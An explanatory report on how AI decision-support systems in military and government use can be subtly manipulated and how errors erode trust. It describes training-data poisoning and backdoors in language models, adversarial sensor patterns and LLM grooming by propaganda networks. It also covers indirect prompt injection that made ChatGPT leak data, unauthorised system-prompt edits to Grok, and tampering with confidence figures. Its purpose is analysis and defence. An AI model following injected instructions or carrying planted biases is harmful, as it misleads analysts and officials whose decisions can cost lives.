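# How subtle manipulation of AI outputs erodes trust in military and government decision-making

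## What does it mean to trust an AI recommendation?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to find targets and summarise intelligence. Civil agencies use them to pick out tax returns, benefit claims or visa applications that an official should examine more closely. The software helps only if its output is mostly right and people act on it sensibly. An adversary who can alter the output slightly without anyone noticing can damage both its accuracy and people's ability to use it well.

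An intelligence analyst is watching satellite images of a road. The software draws a box around a vehicle parked under some trees and labels it a mobile missile launcher, with 91% confidence. The vehicle may drive off at any moment, and the analyst has about a minute to decide. She can accept the label and pass it up the chain of command, use the minute to check it against an older image, or reject it because the vehicle looks to her like a fuel truck. She does not know how the software reached its answer and has no time to find out. Her choice will depend a good deal on how accurate the software was on the last few hundred vehicles, or on how accurate she remembers it being.

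### What these systems do today

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the military uses of AI that governments and vendors, mostly American, had proposed or begun to sell. Some of the software helps commanders track events, for instance by mapping friendly and enemy forces or spotting unusual ship movements. Some helps them plan by selecting artillery targets, matching weapons to them or drafting courses of action. Other products forecast events as varied as a machine breaking down and a country sliding into unrest. The paper advises extra scrutiny of forecasts unless they rest on well-understood physics. Several armies already use such software in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) mentions Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, which pools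 data from battlefield sensors.

The main American example is the Maven Smart System. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it grew out of Project Maven, a narrow experiment the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The data-analysis company Palantir is now its main contractor. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, followed the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the system through a series of exercises. Maven takes in data from satellites and other sensors, and its computer-vision algorithms highlight images for analysts to review. When soldiers choose a target, the software sends the request through the chain of command for approval, then to the unit that will fire, and then back to the analysts who assess the damage. Probasco writes that without Maven,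 people do all this by hand, which is slow and prone to error.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites two senior Pentagon officials who said that the number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the officials said the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut work that once took hours or days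 to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools.

Much less evidence is available about Maven's accuracy. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on its performance in the war, and the officials' September figures are counts of users and strikes, not of correct identifications.

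### What counts as doing the job well

Operational effectiveness is how well an organisation does its task. It has four measures: how many of its decisions are correct, how fast it makes them, how many staff it needs, and whether it can keep working under attack. A system can improve one of these and worsen another. Speed and staffing are far easier to measure than correctness, because someone has to check after a strike or a refused claim whether the decision was right. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that this later check matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in the same article that American leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military success.

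The best-known claim for Maven concerns staff. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history, so this is a striking comparison. The basis for it is fairly soft. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, attended a development exercise and read press reports. The study gives no measurement behind the two numbers, and many of the people it drew on had helped to build the system. It seems safe to believe that Maven saves a great deal of labour. Whether 20 people with Maven choose the right targets as often as 2,000 did without it is a separate matter, and the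 comparison does not settle it. (The claim has also grown in the retelling: Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but Probasco's hundredfold difference is in staff.)

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people had to make all of those decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, about what the analyst has for her vehicle. Nobody can check very much in that time, so a lot depends on whether the user trusts the software.

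### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's confidence that a system will give good advice when the user cannot be sure. Reliance is acting on that advice. This distinction follows *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People form beliefs about a system from what they see and hear of it. Those beliefs shape their attitude, which shapes what they intend to do, and they carry out the intention only if circumstances allow. An analyst may therefore trust the software and still not use it, because calling up its evidence takes longer than a minute. She may also distrust it but accept its label because she has nothing else to go on.

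A questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to what users will do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured behaviour directly. It defines appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires the user to tell the difference. Suppose the software labels nine vehicles in ten correctly and an analyst accepts every label. She will be right 90% of the time, which may be better than she would do unaided, but she hasn't shown that she can catch the software's errors, and her accuracy will fall if the software's does. This research is limited because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and only two used people who knew the subject or the AI system.

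Some philosophers and engineers object to using the word "trust" for AI at all, because people trust one another's motives as well as their competence, and software has no motives. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines trust in a system as having positive expectations of how it will perform. It also keeps the older idea that trust requires risk. On that view, an analyst who could verify every label without effort would not need to trust the system.

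How well these expectations hold up depends partly on what they are based on. Lee and See distinguish a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on several of these can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. If an analyst knows Maven only by its past results, a handful of strange results can destroy her trust. A colleague who also understands why the algorithm struggles with snow can attribute the same results to the weather.

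### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Over-trust exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, and under-trust (Lee and See call it distrust) falls short of it. The task matters because a system can be excellent at finding tanks in a desert and poor at finding them in a town. Lee and See therefore add that trust should be specific to the function that has proved reliable and should change when conditions change.

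Maven's early users eventually came close to this. Probasco describes soldiers who first dismissed the software as useless, accepted it as they gained experience, and later switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. Once, they noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm and helped the developers improve it. But these soldiers worked alongside the engineers, and most of the 100,000 people who now use Maven presumably do not.

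Poorly calibrated trust leads people to rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper set much of the vocabulary, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the event they want to detect is. They used a third term, "abuse", for managers and designers automating a job without regard for how it affects the people still doing it. Whoever gave the analyst one minute per vehicle made a similar choice, which may affect her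 error rate more than her character does.

Automation bias is one of two tendencies that push users away from calibrated trust. It leads them to follow automated advice, or miss what it fails to flag, because they don't check enough. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst commits an error of commission if the software labels a fuel truck a launcher and she passes the label on. She commits an error of omission if she misses a real launcher because the software drew no box around it and she never looked at that corner of the image. Omissions are harder to discover afterwards because the log contains no alert to review.

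Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. An analyst shows it if she sees the software mistake a bus for a tank and from then on prefers her own worse guesses. The soldiers who switched off a failing algorithm did not show it, because they had good grounds. Something similar to algorithm aversion can happen with machines that don't use AI. Balis and O'Neill relate that French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. Researchers have run experiments to find out which of the two tendencies is stronger among soldiers and officials, and the answer seems to depend on who the users are and how much they know about AI.

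### Manipulation, error and sabotage

Subtle manipulation is deliberate distortion of a system's data, instructions, outputs or explanations that is small or rare enough to pass as normal operation. For example, an adversary might plant doctored photographs in a model's training data so that the model mistakes launchers under a certain kind of netting for trucks.

Ordinary AI errors are unintentional. Probasco and colleagues explain that AI systems tend to fail when they meet conditions unlike those in their training data. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from images of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Open sabotage is deliberate, but it is obvious. If an adversary jams the satellite link, the analyst's screen goes blank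 and she knows she must work some other way.

To an analyst, manipulation and ordinary error look the same. If a system labels a launcher as a truck, nothing on the screen shows whether snow or an enemy caused the mistake. The cause still matters to the organisation. Ordinary errors cluster where the system is weak, so developers can look for them by testing it in different weather and terrain. An adversary can choose which cases to corrupt, and would sensibly choose important ones that testers are unlikely to try. Balis and O'Neill expect sophisticated adversaries to inject false data into military systems or swamp them with irrelevant material. Their forecast is plausible, but most publicly recorded failures so far look like ordinary error.

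Manipulation can do harm in two ways. First, users may follow bad advice, as when an analyst lets a launcher go because the software called it a truck. This works best on people who trust the system, and only while they suspect nothing. Second, users may stop following good advice because they have seen or heard of enough wrong answers to doubt the right ones. The adversary does not need to stay hidden to cause this second harm, and may even gain from being discovered. A targeting cell of 20 people that no longer believes its software cannot do by hand the work that once took 2,000 people.

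## How can AI outputs be distorted without users noticing?

A target recommendation passes through several stages before it reaches an analyst's screen, and an adversary could interfere at any of them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sketches a system in which software agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians. Before the system can run, developers have to train a model on older data, and somebody has to write the instructions that tell it how to behave.

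Developers test such systems before release, usually by measuring how often they are right across a large set of examples. This is a poor way to catch subtle manipulation. Suppose a model labels 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, and ten of the images show launchers under one kind of netting. An attacker who makes the model miss all ten lowers its score by about 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone moves a score on a test of that size by about 0.2 points, so nobody would investigate the drop. If the test set has no launchers under that netting, the score does not change. Testers can also look for particular attacks, but the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) says the US Air Force cannot test for all of them, and it treats strong cyber defence as the first line of protection.

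### Training data

Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material, such as the doctored launcher photographs mentioned earlier, in the data a model learns from. The attacker needs to control a small part of that data but doesn't need access to the finished model. Language models are more exposed than military image classifiers because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

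Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see the model behave normally.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. If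 the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The team measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. It was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model but needed no more poisoned documents. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

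The backdoor in the main experiment produced gibberish, an obvious fault that an intelligence analyst would reject at once. Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. ExecutiveGov, a trade site for government contractors, has described the result as holding for a model "of any size", which goes beyond what the experiment showed.

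A 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, comes closer to subtle manipulation. It used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A summary that consistently made one commander sound slightly worse would still read well. The evidence suggests that planting a crude fault takes few documents and that small biases are possible, but nobody in these experiments planted a specific, believable falsehood in a model as large as those governments now use.

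### Sensors

An attacker can also leave the model alone and change what its sensors pick up, which researchers call an adversarial or evasion attack. A carefully designed pattern, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, can make a model mislabel an image. The attacker must control either the scene in front of the sensor or the network that carries the data, and it helps to know something about the model. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives the example of someone altering drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. Ordinary tests will miss the weakness because their images don't contain these designed patterns.

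By the early 2020s, academics had published thousands of papers on these attacks, many of which implied that military AI was in constant danger. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the think tank RAND, examined how well the attacks would work in the field. It began with digital attacks on a simple image classifier. Attackers who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and even those who knew nothing about it cut it to 18%.

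The researchers then tested the printed patterns outdoors, fixing them to a Jeep, driving it around an area of high desert and filming it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They also gave themselves complete knowledge of the three models they were trying to fool. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero in digital trials, but on the real Jeep they stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an adversary facing real surveillance aircraft would need patterns at least as large as football fields. Video makes hiding harder still, because an attack that fools the model in 99 of every 100 frames still leaves the vehicle detected every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second.

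Tests with radar gave a similar result. In a simulation, the team placed small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, on top of vehicles. The model's detection score fell from 57% to 32%, then returned to 56% after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, and that cheaper methods, such as ordinary camouflage, often worked better.

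That conclusion still seems reasonable for the attacks RAND examined, but the study covered only attacks that hide things from a system. It excluded decoys, which make a system report things that aren't there, although the researchers noted that enough false reports could overwhelm the people checking them and force them to ignore the AI. The researchers also assumed that the adversary had not broken into the network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees, partly on the basis of the RAND study, that academic attacks may fail in real conditions. It adds that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical, provided the attacker can get in.

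The larger change since 2022 is that armed forces now use language models as well as the kind of software RAND studied, which recognises images, radar returns and voices. The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and Maven reportedly works with Claude. A false sentence on a website reaches a language model intact, unlike a printed pattern meant to fool image recognition, which blurs with distance.

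### Documents the system retrieves

Many systems answer questions by searching the web or an internal archive and passing the results to a language model, which writes the answer. To distort that answer, an attacker only has to publish something the search will pick up. Developers cannot test for this in advance because the misleading document may not exist yet. The answer also looks trustworthy because it comes with a source. Military systems are exposed too. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix commercial and public information with their own.

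The best-documented attempt of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material and are unconnected with the newspaper. The developers of one language model removed the network's sites from their training data. Their paper, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), says a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy all their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network's "potential intent" was to make chatbots repeat propaganda. This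 intent is inferred from how the sites behave, and the inference is fairly good because so few people seem to read them.

It is much less clear whether the network has succeeded. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted answers that mentioned a claim only to call it disinformation. They ran their own audit from Manchester and Bern, asking four chatbots 13 questions and repeating each one to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning.

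Almost all of those citations came from questions about very specific claims that no mainstream outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, meaning topics on which reliable information is scarce, and find little evidence of grooming. Their audit is small and took place on a single day, but later work supports the idea that the topic matters a great deal:

- On well-covered news, chatbots do fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 that used 30 questions built on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Six chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, and Bing's failed more often than not. The German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the Pravda network for only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv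 jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.
- On obscure topics they do badly. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that monitors disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered. Both repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers. Many of those answers named the source or added a caveat. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude in about a fifth.

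Another Russian operation had results in between. Researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Euronews (2026) describes as a fake human rights organisation founded by the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Miller, who co-wrote the study, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's purpose. Another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. The operation's material appeared through 437 links, so a single source could look like many.

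"Data void" and "manipulation" are compatible explanations, since an adversary who wants to mislead a chatbot would sensibly write about something nobody else covers. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues is decent evidence that flooding the web has not distorted chatbots' answers in general, but it doesn't show that planting a claim on a narrow topic fails, and intelligence work involves many narrow topics. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's answers included a plain yes, citing the Russian defence ministry.

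These audits mostly test what chatbots find when they search, and they reveal little about whether propaganda has entered the models' training data. Some evidence suggests that state media can enter that data even when it isn't aimed at AI. In a *Nature* study cited by NPR, models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attributed to the government's control of Chinese-language media.

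### Hidden instructions and changed settings

A retrieved document can contain commands as well as false claims. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one run of text, and it may follow an instruction in the document as though the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker has to get the document in front of the system, perhaps by emailing it to someone or posting it online. People reading the document may not notice the instruction, and testers cannot try every possible wording. ExecutiveGov relays reports that researchers used this method in experiments to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to take over a smart home system. An instruction to leave one paragraph out of a summary would be much harder to spot than either of these, because the user would have to know the paragraph existed.

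The organisation that runs a language model gives it standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives with every question and users normally never see. An attacker needs an insider's access or stolen administrator credentials to change these instructions. Tests done before the change would not reveal it, and neither would inspecting the model, because the model itself stays the same.

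On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor answers around the clock. The case shows that one person with the right access can alter what a widely used system tells everybody, without poisoning any data. Users noticed within hours because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. The change might well have lasted longer if it had applied only to questions about South Africa.

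### The confidence figure and the explanation

An attacker may need to change only the confidence figure attached to a recommendation, not the recommendation itself. The launcher label in the earlier example came with a confidence of 91%, and an analyst with little time will probably check a 60% label before a 99% one. The figure is useful only if about 91 of every 100 labels marked 91% are correct.

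An attacker can inflate an AI system's confidence figures without changing its labels. A confidence of 91% corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. If the attacker alters the last step of the calculation to square the odds, they become about 100 to 1, and the screen shows 99%. The same change raises 60% to 69%. In a system that chooses between two labels, the same label remains the more likely one, so a test that counts correct labels gives the same score. Only a test that compares the confidence figures with the results would find the change. The attacker must control the end of the model's calculation or the program that displays the results, which in practice means breaking into the system or working for the supplier.

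Explanations have a similar weakness. The software often produces its reasons separately from its recommendation, so someone can alter one without changing the other. Testers who score recommendations may never grade the reasons, and researchers have run experiments to see how manipulated explanations affect people's decisions. The sources shown beside an answer may also fail to support it, even without an attack. A Washington University in St. Louis study, reported by NPR, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

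### Telling an attack from a malfunction

No government or supplier appears to have publicly confirmed that an adversary manipulated a decision-support system in military service. Saltini wrote in 2024 that adversaries were "likely already" working to exploit such weaknesses, but named no case. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses what poisoned terrain data might do to a surveillance model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the United States had used decision-support systems against Iran, say researchers have observed poisoning, spoofed inputs and hidden triggers in experiments. All of these writers argue that the danger is serious, so they would presumably have cited a real case if they had known of one. Their silence is still only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because armed forces keep such incidents secret and a victim of successful manipulation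 may not know about it.

Distortion can go unnoticed partly because many attacks imitate faults that occur anyway. In RAND's experiments with voice recordings, software that named the right speaker 82% of the time dropped to 70% under a sophisticated attack designed for use against AI. It dropped to 32% when the researchers simply lowered the recordings' sampling rate, which discards some of the sound. Cutting that rate by just 10% significantly reduced accuracy, and a human listener could not hear the difference. An analyst who saw the software fail on such a recording could easily blame a bad radio or a weak signal, and would usually be right.

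A language model's answers to the same question can also vary by chance. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the answers fell into four categories, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact. A user who asks once sees only one answer and can't tell how the others would have differed. If that answer is wrong, the cause could be a planted article, chance, or both. Even specialists who had time to repeat their questions and trace the sources disagree about how much of the chatbots' trouble with Russian propaganda is due to deliberate manipulation.

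Homeland Security Newswire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article does not say that anyone had tampered with the data. To find out whether anyone had, investigators would need a record of the data, documents and instructions the system was using at the time, which an analyst reading the recommendation would not normally have.

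## How much trust do a few visible errors cost?

An analyst who cannot tell an attack from a malfunction will probably react to both the same way, so experiments with ordinary errors are a reasonable guide to how manipulation affects trust. In these experiments, a few visible errors usually lower trust. The size of the drop depends a good deal on which errors people notice and how serious those errors look. Some of the best-known results are less clear-cut than they first appear.

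### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The idea that people are unusually hard on machines owes much to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three, people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Before the main task, participants in most of the studies saw the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's.

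The model did better in all five studies. People's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in the student forecasts and 90–97% more in the airline forecasts. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Watching a person make mistakes, often larger ones, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the person.

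This is good evidence that people can reject a better forecaster after watching it err, but it is weaker evidence about rare errors. The students were very hard to predict. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the model came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, so participants saw it miss repeatedly. They also had to commit to one forecaster in advance, whereas an analyst can accept one label and reject the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

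People don't seem to start out hostile to algorithms. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found that lay people follow advice more closely when they think an algorithm produced it. In Dietvorst's studies, participants who had not yet seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. Both sets of results are fairly consistent with the idea that many people begin with a favourable view of algorithms and revise it once they see mistakes.

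### An experiment with deliberate attacks

Researchers who study attacks on AI have paid very little attention to the people using it. For a position paper on human factors in adversarial analysis, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, such as the printed patterns that RAND tested. They filtered the list by keyword, compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the results by hand. Only nine papers dealt meaningfully with the humans involved. The automatic steps may have missed some, and the list excludes general research on trust, but the true share is probably still tiny.

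*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few experiments to combine the two subjects. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and asked them to sort photographs of birds into nine kinds with help from an image classifier that was 96% accurate on test photographs. For each photograph, participants gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and then gave a final answer.

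The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the model would get them wrong. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others chose birds that people were likely to feel sure about, based on a pilot in which 179 people worked without the model. They also varied the type of wrong answer, which made no significant difference. Participants then identified the birds in ten more unaltered pictures of medium difficulty. The model got all ten right, so anyone who rejected its advice at this stage made a mistake.

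People who had seen the model's errors on birds they were sure about agreed with the model less often on the last ten pictures (p = 0.031). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of pictures had no effect. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in reliance between participants. These people also rated their trust lower, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.07). Lu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it.

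The result for switching deserves some weight because switching comes closer than the broader measure of reliance to showing whether people took the advice. The broader measure counts every final answer that matches the model's, including answers the participant would have given anyway. Since the model was right on all ten pictures, that measure is the same as the participant's score, and one group may have been slightly better at identifying birds. With three outcomes to test, though, a single p-value of 0.031 is fairly modest evidence. The finding is plausible but should be replicated with more people.

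A larger limit of the experiment is that the researchers attacked the model in every group, so no participants saw it working normally. The researchers can compare errors on familiar birds with errors on random ones, but they cannot measure how much the attacks reduced trust overall. Five errors in 16 pictures is also a high rate. A participant who spotted all five would have seen a 96% accurate model get at most 69% of the pictures right. If targeting software began to mislabel almost a third of vehicles, its users would probably soon report a fault.

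### Why errors on easy cases do most damage

The simplest explanation for Lu's result is that people can see errors on easy cases. None of the task's three steps involved telling participants the right answer, so they could recognise a mistake only if they knew the bird. Half of the 16 pictures showed birds that people tended to be sure about. Five errors placed at random would fall on two or three of these pictures on average, while the deliberate placement aimed for all five. The group that relied less on the model may have noticed about twice as many errors.

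An analyst studying satellite images will notice at once if the software labels a city bus as a missile launcher, but she may never find out if it mislabels a fuel truck under some trees. Errors she can see are therefore the most useful to an adversary who wants her to lose trust in the software, though an adversary who wants to mislead her needs errors she will miss.

People may also give more weight to a mistake on an easy case. Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), argue that people judge AI by what humans find difficult, so they treat failure on a simple task as strong evidence that the system is generally poor. But AI can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well overall, and in their laboratory experiments this habit distorted people's beliefs and could lead them to reject a useful system. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, equally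 unhelpful answers reduced trust more when they were less like the answer a person would expect.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two explanations because its participants saw every error. In the study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures fell on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the rest. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

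This suggests that visibility explains a good part of Lu's result. When everyone can see all the errors, the ease of the tasks seems to matter much less. The question isn't settled, because drawing diagrams and identifying birds are different tasks, and because participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

The bids also count against the idea that people always overreact to errors. Suppose a participant expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and cared only about the money. She should have bid 45 cents after seeing one failure in ten and 25 cents after seeing five. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. People undervalued the tool when it was good, but they also reacted too weakly as it got worse. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some of the caution may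 reflect doubts about themselves.)

### One bad mistake

Manipulation meant to pass as normal operation would produce fewer errors than Lu's participants saw. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a single error. Its 364 online participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. Each person saw 14 images, and the classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm. The false alarm was serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point.

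Trust fell most in the military setting when a serious false alarm appeared last. Participants who saw it rated their trust 0.85 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who saw no error. With a minor false alarm in the same position, the average rating was slightly higher than with no error. The corresponding drop for a serious error in the social media setting was 0.55 points and was not significant. One participant complained that the classifier had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one".

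One visible error in 14 can greatly reduce trust if it is serious and fresh in the user's mind. It is less certain that late errors are worse in general. Each condition had only about 23 people, who rated their trust right after the last image, when a late error would have been most vivid. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that had seen no error, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also cite an earlier study by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors did more harm at the start of an interaction than at the end. Freel and colleagues did not test whether anyone would have followed the classifier's next answer.

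### A simple model of trust

A rare error can have a large effect on trust if the analyst gives errors more weight than successes. Suppose she keeps two running totals, *a* for correct outputs and *b* for errors, and her trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Both totals start at 1, so her trust starts at 0.5. She then sees 19 correct outputs and one error, which means the software has been right 95% of the time. If the error counts once, *a* is 20 and *b* is 2, and her trust is 20/22, or 0.91. If she gives an error five times the weight of a success, *b* is 6 and her trust is 20/26, or 0.77.

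More experience with the software does not raise a user's trust to match its accuracy. If the software is right a share *r* of the time and the user weighs each error *w* times as heavily as a correct output, her trust eventually settles at *r*/(*r* + *w*(1 − *r*)).

| Share of outputs the user sees to be correct | Long-run trust if an error counts once | Long-run trust if an error counts five times |
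|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 69% | 0.69 | 0.31 |

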